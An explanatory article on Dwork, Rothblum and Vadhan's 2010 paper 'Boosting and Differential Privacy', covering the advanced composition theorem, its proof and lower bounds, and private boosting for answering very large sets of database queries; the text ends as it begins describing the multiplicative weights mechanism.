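# "Boosting and Differential Privacy" by Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan

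## Differential privacy and the cost of repeated analyses

*Boosting and Differential Privacy* is a theoretical computer science paper by Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft Research, Guy Rothblum of Princeton University and Salil Vadhan of Harvard University. It appeared in October 2010 in the proceedings of the IEEE Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS), pages 51–60. It is about differential privacy, a mathematical standard for releasing statistics about a group of people while limiting what anyone can learn about any single member.

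The paper has two main results. The first, later called the advanced composition theorem, bounds how much privacy a person loses when many analyses use their data. Under this bound, the loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of analyses, while under the general rule before 2010 it grew in direct proportion. The second result is boosting for queries, a method for privately answering a very large set of questions about a database, even when the questions far outnumber the people in it.

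Differential privacy has since become widely used. NIST, the US standards agency, noted in 2025 that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau had deployed it successfully.

### How harmless statistics combine

*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives a simple example of the problem. An employer that pays for its staff's healthcare may be able to see how many employees are currently receiving cancer treatment. Suppose the count is 40 the day before a new employee starts and 41 the day after, and nothing else has changed. Neither number is sensitive by itself, but together they reveal that the new employee is being treated for cancer.

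Refusing suspicious questions does not solve the problem. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, imagines an analyst who asks how many people in a dataset have some trait, and then how many have the trait and are not 84-year-old jazz saxophonists. Both answers are totals over a large group, but the difference between them may reveal whether one man has the trait. Removing names and addresses does not solve the problem either, because the remaining details are often enough to match a row to a person in another public dataset.

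An obvious remedy is to add random error to each answer. The difficulty is deciding how much error is enough and knowing how much protection remains after a hundred or a thousand answers. Both require a quantitative definition of privacy.

### The definition

The standard model treats a database as a list of n rows, one for each person. Two databases are adjacent if they have the same size and differ in one person's row. A mechanism is a randomised algorithm that takes a database and releases an output, which may be a number, a table or something more elaborate. A mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent databases x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

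Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come only from the mechanism's random choices. The definition makes no assumption about where the data came from or what an attacker already knows, and the inequality must hold for every pair of adjacent databases. Because x and x′ can be swapped, the inequality limits both increases and decreases in probability. When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1 + ε. At ε = 0.1, changing one person's data can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of about 1.105.

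Differential privacy limits the extra harm that comes to a person from taking part in an analysis, but the analysis may still reveal something about that person. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced the definition, gives the example of Alice, whom an attacker knows to be a smoker. If a differentially private study shows that smoking and lung disease go together, the attacker will conclude that Alice is at high risk, but would have concluded the same if she had stayed out of the study.

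That article calls two databases adjacent when one contains an additional person. Replacing a row means removing one person and adding another, so a mechanism that is ε-differentially private under this convention is 2ε-differentially private under the one Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan use.

The definition above is the strict, or pure, form. The relaxed form, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small allowance:

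Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Vadhan interprets δ as an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as publishing the entire dataset. δ therefore has to be far smaller than 1/n. A mechanism that publishes one randomly chosen person's full row satisfies the relaxed definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, but it is clearly not private. Steinke suggests values such as ε ≈ 1 and δ no larger than one in a million.

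Much of what follows depends on a finer quantity, the privacy loss. Suppose that the true database is x and that the mechanism releases the output y. The privacy loss at y is

ln( Pr[M(x) = y] / Pr[M(x′) = y] ),

or the same ratio of densities when outputs are continuous. It measures how strongly the output points towards x and away from x′. A loss of zero means that the two databases explain the output equally well, and a negative loss means that the output points towards the wrong one. Since y is random, the loss is random too. Pure ε-differential privacy keeps it between −ε and ε for every possible output. For the relaxed form it is sufficient that the loss stays at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every pair of adjacent databases.

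### Noise for a single count

The Laplace mechanism is the basic tool for achieving pure differential privacy. It adds random noise to a numerical answer. The amount of noise depends on the query's sensitivity, which is the most the true answer can change when one person's row changes. A count has sensitivity 1, while a company's total payroll has a far higher sensitivity, equal to the gap between the highest and lowest possible salaries.

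The noise follows the Laplace distribution with scale b, whose density at z is (1/2b) · e^(−|z|/b). It is symmetric about zero and has a standard deviation of √2 · b. ("Boosting and Differential Privacy" mistakenly gives the standard deviation as b.) The densities at two points a distance d apart differ by a factor of at most e^(d/b). Changing one person's row shifts the whole curve by at most the sensitivity, so if b equals the sensitivity divided by ε, the density at any output changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

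With ε = 0.5, the noise added to the employer's count has scale 1/0.5 = 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.8. Noise of this kind with scale b exceeds b · ln(1/β) in size with probability β, so the released figure is within 6 of the true count 95 per cent of the time. It gives the employer little help in telling a true count of 41 from a true count of 40. Any released figure of 41 or more is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely under 41 as under 40, and no figure has a higher ratio. Someone who initially thought the two counts equally likely could therefore become at most about 62 per cent confident in 41.

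In the same example, the privacy loss is random. Suppose the true count is 41. Half of the time the released figure is 41 or more, and the loss is +0.5. About 30 per cent of the time the figure is 40 or less and the loss is −0.5, so the output misleads the employer. In the remaining 20 per cent or so, the figure is between 40 and 41 and the loss is between −0.5 and +0.5.

Noise also keeps the employer from learning much by subtracting the count before the hire from the count after it. With independent noise on each count, the difference between the two released figures has a standard deviation of 4, while the fact the employer is after changes the difference by only 1. But if the employer could ask the same question 1,000 times on the same day and get fresh noise each time, the average of the answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.09, which is small enough to reveal the true count.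 The answers together would then protect nobody, even though each one is private at ε = 0.5.

### Adding up the losses

Composition means running several private mechanisms on the same people's data and asking what guarantee holds for all the outputs together. The simplest rule, basic composition, is that the ε values add. If k mechanisms with independent randomness have parameters ε₁, …, ε_k, then for any list of outputs y₁, …, y_k the probability of the whole list is a product, and so

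Pr[M(x) = (y₁, …, y_k)] / Pr[M(x′) = (y₁, …, y_k)] = ∏ Pr[M_j(x) = y_j] / Pr[M_j(x′) = y_j]

≤ ∏ e^(ε_j) = e^(ε₁ + … + ε_k).

The privacy losses from the separate outputs add, and each is at most the ε of the mechanism that produced the output. The argument also holds when an analyst works adaptively, choosing each analysis after seeing the earlier results. Each factor is then a probability conditional on the earlier outputs, and its bound holds whichever mechanism the analyst picked. In the relaxed form, the δ values add as well, so k mechanisms that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private are together (kε, kδ)-differentially private.

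The rule is useful, though its proof is short. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues describe two hospitals with overlapping patients, each of which publishes an ε-differentially private analysis. A patient of both has a guarantee of 2ε, even if the hospitals don't coordinate. Designers of larger systems can treat ε as a budget, fixing the total in advance and dividing it among the parts.

Repeated analyses use up the privacy budget quickly. Under basic composition, releasing k counts with a fixed total of ε allows ε/k for each, so each count needs Laplace noise of scale k/ε. With a total of 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.8 for a single count, but about 283 for each of a hundred counts. That might be tolerable in a national survey, but it would make a count of 40 patients useless. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan point out that the problem is almost entirely with ε. Requiring δ to be below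 1/k makes little difference because δ has to be tiny anyway, whereas shrinking ε to that level makes the expected error of the Laplace mechanism grow in proportion to k.

For some sets of queries, the noise doesn't have to grow with the number of queries. In a histogram, each person falls into exactly one bin, so adding or removing a person changes one count by 1 and leaves the rest alone. Noise of scale 1/ε on every bin is therefore enough, however many bins there are. The scale of this noise depends on the total change that one person can cause across all the answers, so the hard case is when a single person can affect every answer.

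### Why pure privacy allows nothing better

Linear growth in the noise seems excessive even in the hard case. Averaging k answers to the same question reduces the noise by a factor of √k, so noise that grew like √k would be enough to stop the employer's averaging attack. For a hundred counts, each would need noise with a standard deviation of about 28, a tenth of what basic composition requires. Resisting one attack doesn't prove privacy, but it suggests that the simple sum may overstate the danger.

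Under the pure definition, however, the sum is exact, as Steinke shows with the Laplace mechanism. Suppose one person's row raises all k counts by 1, so that each count is one higher under x than under x′, and every count receives noise of scale k/ε. If every released figure is at or above its true value under x, each figure is exactly e^(ε/k) times as likely under x as under x′. Multiplying the k factors gives e^ε, which equals the bound from basic composition, so no smaller ε can be correct for this mechanism.

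Such an output requires all k noise values to be positive. Each is independently positive with probability one half, so this happens with probability 2^−k. With 20 counts that is about one in a million, and with 100 about one in 10^30. In an ordinary run some of the noise values are positive and some negative, and much of the evidence they give about the person cancels out. But the inequality in pure differential privacy has to hold for every output, so outputs that almost never occur determine ε.

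The relaxed definition can avoid the problem in the example because δ allows for outputs that are rare enough. If the total loss has to stay below some smaller ε only with probability 1 − δ, a better bound may be possible.

### Square-root growth before 2010

Researchers had found the square-root growth before anyone defined differential privacy. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied databases that hold one secret bit for each of n people and answer questions of the form "how many people in this subset have a 1?" They showed that an efficient attacker who can ask enough such questions can reconstruct nearly the whole database if the noise in each answer is much smaller than √n. In joint work with Dwork, they also found that much less noise is safe when the number of questions is well below n.

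Dwork and Nissim (2004), in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, extended the positive result to databases with many attributes per person. The proof uses an "evolution of confidence" argument about an attacker who knows every row except one and wants to learn a yes-or-no fact about that row. The attacker's confidence is the log-odds of the fact, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the attacker assigns to it. Each noisy answer moves the confidence up or down a little, so over T answers it follows a random walk. The mechanism counts as private if the confidence almost never moves more than a chosen distance γ from its starting value.

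The mechanism tosses R fair coins and adds the number of heads, minus R/2, to the true count. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a single answer can move the attacker's confidence by at most about 1/√R. These steps mostly cancel, since their average is only about 1/R, far below the maximum. Azuma's inequality limits how far a sum of bounded steps can stray from its expected course, even when each step depends on the ones before. It implies that after T answers the attacker's confidence is almost certainly within about √T/√R of where it started. Noise of about √T/γ is therefore enough to keep the total movement below γ. If all T steps went the same way, the total movement would be T/√R, and the noise would again have to grow linearly, to about T/γ.

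The people in the database are only a sample of some population, so a count would vary by about √n even without added noise. When the number of queries is well below n, the added noise can be smaller than this variation. Blum, Dwork and colleagues (2005) called the amount of noise surprisingly small in *Practical Privacy*.

The proof in the 2004 paper relied on the exact shape of the coin-flip noise, covered only counting queries on one database, and assumed that the rows were statistically independent. The 2006 definition removed the assumption about the rows and came with a composition rule for all kinds of private mechanisms. But the square-root bound no longer held, because the earlier notions of privacy had allowed a large loss with negligible probability and the pure definition did not. The (ε, δ) form, which Dwork and other colleagues introduced the same year, allowed such losses again,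 but the general rule for combining mechanisms was still to add up their privacy losses.

By 2010, there was a general rule under which the bound on total privacy loss grew linearly with the number of analyses. A bound that grew only with the square root was known for particular mechanisms that answered all their queries from a single database. Nobody had shown whether the square-root bound would hold for arbitrary mechanisms, known only by their ε and δ, when an adversary can choose each new mechanism, and even the database it runs on, based on everything released so far.

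## The advanced composition theorem and its proof

Dwork and colleagues proved that the square-root bound holds in this generality. They first had to define exactly what an adversary may do, and they adapted a definition from cryptography. In one standard test of an encryption scheme, an attacker submits pairs of messages and receives an encryption of the left message every time or of the right message every time. The scheme is secure if the attacker can't tell which. The composition experiment has the same structure, but with pairs of databases instead of messages.

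### The composition experiment

The experiment has k rounds. In round i, the adversary picks two adjacent databases x_i and x′_i, a mechanism from some permitted family, and any parameters the mechanism takes, such as the query to answer. In Experiment 0 the mechanism always runs on x_i, and in Experiment 1 it always runs on x′_i. The adversary sees each output but doesn't know which experiment is under way, and it can use all earlier outputs to make its next choice.

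The adversary's view consists of its coin tosses and all k outputs. A family of mechanisms is (ε, δ)-differentially private under k-fold adaptive composition if, for every adversary, the views in the two experiments satisfy the (ε, δ)-differential privacy inequality.

In the paper's example, x_i always contains Bob's data, and x′_i is the same database with junk in place of his row. Experiment 0 is then the real world, in which Bob lets k organisations use his data, and Experiment 1 is an ideal world in which none of the results depends on his data. If the two views are hard to tell apart, someone who has seen all k results still can't tell with any confidence whether Bob's data was ever used.

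The databases in different rounds can be unrelated. The first could be a hospital's patient records, the second a tax register from ten years later and the third a phone company's call logs, and Bob could be the only person in all three. The organisations can also use different mechanisms. Since the adversary chooses both databases in full each round, the guarantee covers even attackers who can influence what data an organisation collects next.

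The experiment requires that each mechanism use fresh randomness, that ε and δ be set in advance, and that each mechanism finish before the next one starts. Steinke notes that later researchers relaxed the last two requirements and that the standard results mostly carry over.

### The theorem

Theorem III.3 of the paper concerns k mechanisms that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private. For any δ′ > 0, they are together (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differentially private under adaptive composition, where

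ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

The δ values add up, as they do in basic composition. The extra allowance δ′ can be chosen freely, and lowering it from one in a million to one in a trillion raises the first term by only 41 per cent.

The second term bounds the expected total privacy loss, and the first allows for random variation around it. When ε is small, the second term is about kε², which grows linearly with k but has a small coefficient. With δ′ = 10^−6 and small ε, it exceeds the first term, which grows with the square root of k, only when the sum of the two is above about 55. The first term is therefore larger whenever the sum is small enough to be useful.

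### The expected loss from one analysis

The proof begins with a single ε-differentially private mechanism. Its privacy loss can be as high as ε, but Lemma III.2 shows that the expected loss is at most ε(e^ε − 1), or roughly ε². At ε = 0.01, this bound is about a hundredth of the worst case. Dwork and colleagues call this result their key technical contribution.

Steinke explains why the average has to be below ε. It could equal ε only if every possible output were e^ε times as likely under x as under x′. But the probabilities of all outputs sum to 1 under both databases, so outputs more likely under x have to be offset by outputs less likely under x.

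To get the actual bound, write P(y) and Q(y) for the probabilities of output y under x and x′. If x is the true database, the expected loss is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y)/Q(y)).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from information theory, and it is never negative. Adding the divergence in the opposite direction, D(Q‖P), therefore cannot make it smaller:

D(P‖Q) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P) = Σ (P(y) − Q(y)) · ln(P(y)/Q(y)).

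Every logarithm in the last sum lies between −ε and ε, so the sum is at most ε · Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|. For each output y, the larger of the two probabilities is at most e^ε times the smaller, so they differ by at most (e^ε − 1) times the smaller. The smaller probabilities sum to at most 1 over all outputs, so the original sum is at most ε(e^ε − 1).

In the lecture notes *Advanced Composition*, Smith (2025) calculates the expected privacy loss for randomised response, a survey technique in which a respondent answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and falsely otherwise. At ε = 0.1, the answer is true 52.5 per cent of the time and false 47.5 per cent. The privacy loss is +0.1 for a true answer and −0.1 for a false one, so the expected loss is 0.1 × (0.525 − 0.475), or about 0.005. The noisy count of cancer patients behaves similarly, with an expected loss of about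 0.11 at ε = 0.5.

The lemma's bound for ε = 0.1 is 0.0105, about twice the true mean for randomised response. Steinke proves a sharper bound of ε²/2, which is very close to the true mean here. The proof first shows that the average of e^(−loss) is 1, because Σ P(y) · Q(y)/P(y) = Σ Q(y) = 1. Hoeffding's lemma shows that this average is at most e^(−m + ε²/2) for any loss that has mean m and stays between −ε and ε. The exponent therefore can't be negative, so m is at most ε²/2.

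### Adding losses when the choices are adaptive

As in basic composition, the loss for the whole view is the sum of the losses from the k rounds, even when the adversary's choices are adaptive. The adversary's coin tosses add nothing to this sum because they have the same probability in both experiments.

The losses are not independent, because an early output can change which mechanism the adversary picks later. But after any history, the next loss lies between −ε and ε, and its expected value is at most ε(e^ε − 1).

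These facts are enough for Azuma's inequality, which Dwork and Nissim had used in 2004. Subtract from each loss its expected value given the history so far. The running total of what remains is a martingale, meaning that its expected next step is always zero. For steps of this size, Azuma's inequality implies that

Pr[total loss > kε(e^ε − 1) + t · ε√k] ≤ e^(−t²/2)

for any t > 0. Setting t = √(2 ln(1/δ′)) makes the right-hand side equal to δ′ and turns the threshold on the left into ε′. The total loss is therefore at most ε′ except with probability δ′, which is sufficient for (ε′, δ′)-differential privacy. Swapping the two experiments gives the inequality in the other direction.

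An adversary is a little like a gambler with a tiny edge and a limit on each bet. Changing the bets in response to wins and losses can't raise the edge or the limit, so a very large win stays very unlikely.

The central limit theorem implies that the sum of many small losses is close to normally distributed, but Steinke explains that this approximation isn't accurate enough for the proof. Its error is of order 1/√k, or about 0.01 for k = 10,000 analyses, while δ′ might need to be one in a million.

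Lemma III.2 needs only the definition of pure differential privacy, so this proof, unlike the one from 2004, works for any mechanism that satisfies the definition.

### Mechanisms with δ above zero

When δ is above zero, a single loss can be larger than ε, or even infinite. The loss of an (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism can exceed ε by a small amount with probability greater than δ, so the proof can't just set aside an event of probability δ and assume that the loss is at most ε the rest of the time.

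Dwork and colleagues solve this by slightly altering one of the two output distributions. If P and Q satisfy the (ε, δ) inequality in both directions, some distribution P′ satisfies the pure inequality with Q in both directions and gives every event a probability within δ of its probability under P.

One way to construct P′ is to lower P to e^ε · Q wherever it is larger and raise it to e^(−ε) · Q wherever it is smaller. The definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy limits the total excess to δ and the total shortfall to e^(−ε) · δ. If these two amounts differ, there is always enough room between e^(−ε) · Q and e^ε · Q to add or remove the difference, so that the probabilities still sum to 1. The construction moves at most δ of probability in total.

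Making this replacement in every round changes the probability of any set of views by at most kδ. The altered process satisfies pure differential privacy in each round, so the previous argument applies to it, with an additive term of δ′. Adding the two terms gives the theorem's kδ + δ′.

Steinke's proof splits both P and Q into a main part with weight 1 − δ and a remainder with weight δ, such that the two main parts satisfy the pure inequality. After k rounds, the remainders have a combined weight of at most kδ. So the 2010 reduction is sound, and altering one distribution gives the same bound as splitting both.

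### An example with 10,000 analyses

Suppose 10,000 analyses use a person's data, each with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, and δ′ = 10^−6 is acceptable. Basic composition gives a total ε of 100. The advanced composition theorem gives about 6.26, with about 5.26 from the first term and about 1.01 from the second. With the sharper bound on the mean, the second term becomes kε²/2 = 0.5 and the total falls to about 5.76.

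Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, derived the exact optimal bound for when only the mechanisms' ε and δ are known. Here it is about 4.9, so the 2010 formula is a little over a quarter too high.

Randomised response shows why 100 is a large overestimate. After 10,000 answers at ε = 0.01, the total loss has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so it usually lies between −1.5 and 2.5. It reaches 100 only if all 10,000 answers are truthful, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^2989.

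A total ε of 6.26 is still a weak guarantee, as it allows the probability of an outcome to rise by a factor of more than 500. For a total of 1, each analysis would need an ε of about 0.0018, compared with 0.0001 under basic composition. If the analyses are counts with Laplace noise, the theorem reduces the standard deviation of the noise on each from about 14,000 to about 770. Counts with that much noise are useful for a database of a million people but not for one of a few hundred.

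The 2010 theorem is stated for analyses that all have the same ε. Steinke gives a version for unequal values that replaces kε² with the sum of the squares, ε₁² + … + ε_k². One analysis at ε = 0.5 adds as much to this sum as 2,500 analyses at ε = 0.01.

### Where the formula does not help

The theorem can't provide a pure guarantee, because ln(1/δ′) becomes infinite as δ′ goes to zero. For small numbers of analyses, it also gives a worse ε than basic composition. For pure mechanisms, ε′ is below kε only if

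√(2k ln(1/δ′)) < k(2 − e^ε).

The formula gives a smaller total than adding up the ε values of the k analyses only when e^ε < 2 and k > 2 ln(1/δ′)/(2 − e^ε)². With ε = 0.01 and δ′ = 10^−6, it starts to help at 29 analyses, where it lowers the total from 0.29 to 0.286.

The break-even point rises with ε. With the same δ′, it is 35 analyses at ε = 0.1 and 224 at ε = 0.5. The total privacy loss bound for those 224 analyses is about 112 under either rule, which is too large to guarantee meaningful privacy. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for many analyses, each with a small ε.

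When ε is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the formula never beats basic composition, however many analyses there are. This is because Lemma III.2 bounds the average loss by ε(e^ε − 1), which is at least the worst-case loss ε once e^ε reaches 2. The true mean for randomised response, ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), is always below ε. Kairouz and colleagues use this mean in a later formula, which improves on kε at any ε once k is large enough. They use kε instead whenever it is smaller, and anyone using the 2010 theorem can do the same.

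### Why square-root growth is the best possible

A better proof can improve the constants, but it can't replace √k with something that grows more slowly. Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013) showed this in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*. They considered a database that records d yes-or-no attributes for each person, and asked how many people it must contain for an algorithm to estimate the fraction who have each attribute. Any algorithm with approximate differential privacy that estimates all d fractions to within 1/3 needs at least about √d people, ignoring logarithmic factors. An earlier result had shown that pure differential privacy requires about d.

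Advanced composition comes close to this limit. With the total ε fixed, each of the d counts needs noise of about √d. Dividing by n gives an error of about √d/n in each fraction, so a database of somewhat more than √d people is enough. If the total ε grew only like k^0.4, noise of about d^0.4 would be enough, and so would a database of roughly d^0.4 people, which the lower bound rules out.

The proof relies on fingerprinting codes, which Dan Boneh and James Shaw invented to catch people who make illegal copies of films or software. The distributor hides a different string of d bits in each of n legitimate copies. Several buyers may combine their copies to make a pirate version, but wherever all their strings have the same bit, the pirate version is assumed to have that bit too. A good code lets the distributor trace the pirate version to at least one guilty buyer, and almost never to an innocent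 one. Gábor Tardos constructed codes that do this with strings of about n² bits.

Bun and colleagues turn each buyer's string into one person's row in a database. Suppose an algorithm estimates the fraction of 1s in every column to within 1/3, and we then round each estimate to 0 or 1. If a column is all 1s, its estimate is at least 2/3 and rounds to 1. Similarly, a column of all 0s rounds to 0. The rounded answers therefore form a valid pirate string, so the tracing procedure will identify someone in the database.

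Differential privacy makes this impossible. The procedure must name at least one person with probability about 1/n or more. Replacing that person's row can lower the probability by only a factor of e^ε and a small additive δ, so the procedure would still name them fairly often. But they are now innocent, and with a good code the procedure almost never names an innocent person. An accurate algorithm therefore can't be private when d is about n² or more, so n must be at least about √d.

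Steinke proves a version of the lower bound with explicit constants. For small ε, and with δ no more than 1/(100n), the typical error in each of k counts must be at least about √k/(16ε) for some database, provided k is large enough relative to ε²n and the error is below a tenth of n. Laplace noise set by the 2010 theorem has a standard deviation of about 2√(k ln(1/δ′))/ε, which at δ′ = 10^−6 is about 120 times the lower bound. Both grow in proportion to √k. Stronger lower bounds account for part of the gap by including the factor √ln(1/δ).

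The lower bound depends on each query being about a different attribute, so it does not rule out much smaller errors when there are far more queries than attributes.

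## Answering very many queries by private boosting

Noise that grows with the square root of the number of queries is of little help when the queries greatly outnumber the people. Suppose a database holds 1,000 people with 100 yes-or-no attributes each, and an analyst wants to know how many people match each combination of values for every choice of three attributes. That makes about 1.29 million counts, called three-way marginals. Independent noise on each count would have to be at least about √1,290,000 ≈ 1,140, which is more than the number of people. The fingerprinting lower bound does not rule out less noise here, because all of these counts depend on the same 100 attributes.

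Boosting for queries takes a set Q of queries and releases a synopsis, a data structure from which anyone can get an approximate answer to every query in Q. The error grows with a power of log|Q| rather than with √|Q|, where |Q| is the number of queries.

### Earlier methods for large query sets

For a large database, there is a much smaller one that gives nearly the same answers to a huge number of counting queries. If someone draws r rows at random from the large database, the fraction of them that satisfies a query is usually within about √(ln|Q|/r) of the true fraction, for all the queries in Q at once. Publishing these rows would not be private, however, because they are real data.

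In *A Learning Theory Approach to Non-Interactive Database Privacy* (2011), the full version of a 2008 paper, Blum, Ligett and Roth showed how to find such a summary privately. Their mechanism releases a synthetic database, made of artificial rows in the same format as the real ones. Its error on counts is roughly n^(2/3) · log^(1/3)|Q|, so its answers are useful as long as |Q| is well below 2^n. But its running time grows faster than any polynomial in |Q| or in |X|, where X is the data universe, the set of all possible rows. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, |X| is 2^100.

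Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2009), in *On the Complexity of Differentially Private Data Release*, reduced the running time to a polynomial in |X| and |Q|. Their error was about √n · |Q|^o(1), where the second factor grows more slowly than any fixed power of |Q| but faster than log |Q|. They also proved, under strong cryptographic assumptions, that no general method for producing synthetic data can run in time sublinear in |X| or in |Q|. The known obstacles for other kinds of synopsis were weaker, which was one reason Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan allowed any data structure as output.

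### Boosting the queries

Boosting is a machine learning technique that turns a weak learner, whose predictions are only a little better than guessing, into an accurate one. The best-known version is AdaBoost, by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. It starts by giving all training examples equal weight and runs the weak learner on them to get a prediction rule. It then raises the weight of the examples the rule gets wrong, lowers the weight of the others and runs the learner again. After many rounds, a weighted vote of all the rules gives the final prediction.

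Boosting for queries raises and lowers the weights of queries. The weak learner is a base synopsis generator, a private algorithm whose synopsis is accurate for somewhat more than half of the queries. The boosting algorithm must still protect the privacy of the people in the rows, which is difficult because a single row affects the true answers to many queries and so can affect many weights.

Formally, the base generator receives k queries drawn at random from some distribution over Q. (Here k is the number of queries per round, not the total number of analyses.) Whatever the distribution, its synopsis must almost always have an error of at most λ on queries that carry at least 1/2 + η of the total weight. The algorithm then repeats four steps for T rounds:

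1. Draw k queries independently from the current distribution, which is uniform in the first round.
2. Run the base generator on these queries and the database to get a synopsis.
3. Give every query in Q a score. The score is +1 if the synopsis has an error of at most λ on it, −1 if the error is λ + μ or more, and something in between otherwise.
4. Set each query's weight to e^(−α × the sum of its scores so far), where α = ½ ln((1 + 2η)/(1 − 2η)), and rescale the weights into a probability distribution for the next round.

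At the end the algorithm releases all T synopses. To answer a query, a user reads the answer from each synopsis and takes the median.

The accuracy proof follows the one for AdaBoost. Before rescaling, every query starts with a weight of 1, so the total is |Q|. The synopsis in each round is accurate on at least 1/2 + η of the weight, so the round multiplies the total by at most √(1 − 4η²). At η = 1/3 this factor is about 0.745, so with 1.29 million queries the total falls below 1 after 48 rounds. If the median answer to some query were off by more than λ + μ, at least half of the synopses would be that far off, the query's scores would add up to zero or less, and its weight would be at least 1. This is impossible once the total is below 1. In general, T = O(log|Q|/η²) rounds are enough for every answer to be within λ + μ of the true answer.

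### Why the scores are graded

Ordinary AdaBoost uses a sharp distinction between right and wrong. Dwork and colleagues avoid one because a single person could tip many queries from one side to the other. For an error d between λ and λ + μ, they use the score

1 − 2(d − λ)/μ,

which falls steadily from +1 to −1.

Suppose λ = 10, μ = 20, η = 1/3 and each query has sensitivity 1. Changing one person's row raises the error on some query from 15 to 16. The score falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the query's weight before rescaling rises by a factor of e^(0.1α) ≈ 1.08. With a sharp threshold at 15.5, the score would drop from +1 to −1 and the weight would rise by a factor of e^(2α) = 5. The same row could push thousands of other queries over the threshold in that round, and the queries drawn next would reflect the change.

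A larger μ makes the scores less sensitive to any one person, but it loosens the final accuracy guarantee of λ + μ. The privacy analysis determines how large μ has to be.

### The privacy cost of sampling

Let ρ be the largest sensitivity of any query in Q. With the synopses released so far held fixed, the error of each synopsis on each query differs by at most ρ between two adjacent databases, so each score differs by at most 2ρ/μ. Over at most T rounds, the sum of a query's scores differs by at most 2Tρ/μ, so the query's weight differs by a factor of at most e^(2αTρ/μ). The total weight of all queries differs by at most the same factor. A query's probability is its weight divided by this total, so it differs by a factor of at most e^(4αTρ/μ).

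The paper's Claim IV.2 implies that drawing one query is itself a private mechanism, with a privacy loss of at most 4αTρ/μ.

Adaptive composition applies even though the weights carry information about the database from one round to the next. The weights can be computed exactly from the database and the earlier synopses, so each draw is a new mechanism that an analyst could have chosen after seeing the earlier outputs.

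The algorithm makes Tk draws in all. If each loss is small, the advanced composition theorem bounds the total at about

√(2Tk ln(1/δ′)) · 4αTρ/μ.

Setting this equal to ε and solving for μ gives

μ ≈ 4αρ · T^(3/2) · √(2k ln(1/δ′)) / ε.

Since T is of order log|Q|/η² and α is of order η, μ grows like log^(3/2)|Q| · √k · ρ/(εη²). The T runs of the base generator add further privacy loss, which the paper calculates by adding up their ε values.

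### Building a base generator

The remaining task is to construct a synopsis that is accurate for most queries, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan do by adapting an argument from the 2009 paper. Their generator takes the k sampled queries, adds independent noise to the true answers and searches for a synthetic database that fits all k noisy answers. The real database fits these answers to within the noise, so a search over all databases of n rows must succeed. The search uses only the noisy answers, so it causes no further privacy loss.

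A database that fits the k sampled queries will also fit most of the others if k is large compared with the size of the synopsis. Suppose a synopsis takes m bits and is accurate on less than 1/2 + η of the weight. The probability that it looks accurate on all k sampled queries is below (1/2 + η)^k. There are at most 2^m synopses of that length, so the probability that any such inaccurate synopsis fits the whole sample is below 2^m · (1/2 + η)^k. At η = 1/3, sampling about six queries per bit makes this probability negligible.

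Boosting needs advanced composition because k depends on the size of the synopsis. A synthetic database of n rows has n · log₂|X| bits, so k must be larger than n. Under basic composition, μ would grow in proportion to k and the error would exceed the number of people, but under advanced composition the error grows only like √n.

For the three-way marginals, a synthetic database of 1,700 rows has 170,000 bits and requires about a million sampled queries per round. With 48 rounds, a total ε of 1 for the sampling and δ′ = 10^−6, μ is about 5.8 million. Basic composition would require a μ of about 7.4 billion.

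An error of 5.8 million is useless for a database of 1,000 people. For a database of 100 million, it would be about 6 per cent, but adding independent noise to all 1.29 million counts would be far more accurate. With these constants, boosting does better only when Q contains trillions of queries, so the result is mainly about how the error grows.

### Error bounds and running times

Theorem V.4 covers any queries with sensitivity at most ρ. Ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, every answer has an error of at most about

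√(n log|X|) · ρ · log^(3/2)|Q| · log^(3/2)(1/δ) / ε.

Private boosting was the first method for answering very large sets of arbitrary low-sensitivity queries. One such query is the number of different home towns in the database. It changes by at most 1 when one row changes, but it isn't a sum of separate contributions from each row, as a count of rows with some property is.

The running time is |X|^n · |Q|, multiplied by a polynomial in the other parameters, because the base generator may have to try every possible database of n rows. For 30 people with ten yes-or-no attributes each, there are 2^300, or about 10^90, such databases, which is too many for any computer to search.

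For counting queries the search is much easier. The unknowns are the weights of the |X| possible rows, and each noisy answer is a linear constraint on them, so an algorithm for linear programming can find a solution. Theorem V.5 uses the 2009 base generator and gives an error of about

√(n log|X|) · log|Q| · log^(3/2)(1/δ) / ε

on each count, in time polynomial in |X|, |Q| and n. That is feasible with ten yes-or-no attributes, but not with 100, when |X| is about 10^30.

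### Multiplicative weights

For counting queries, a simpler method soon overtook boosting. At the same 2010 conference, Hardt and Rothblum presented *A Multiplicative Weights Mechanism for Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis*, which reweights the possible rows instead of the queries. The mechanism maintains a public estimate of the database, a distribution over X that starts out uniform.

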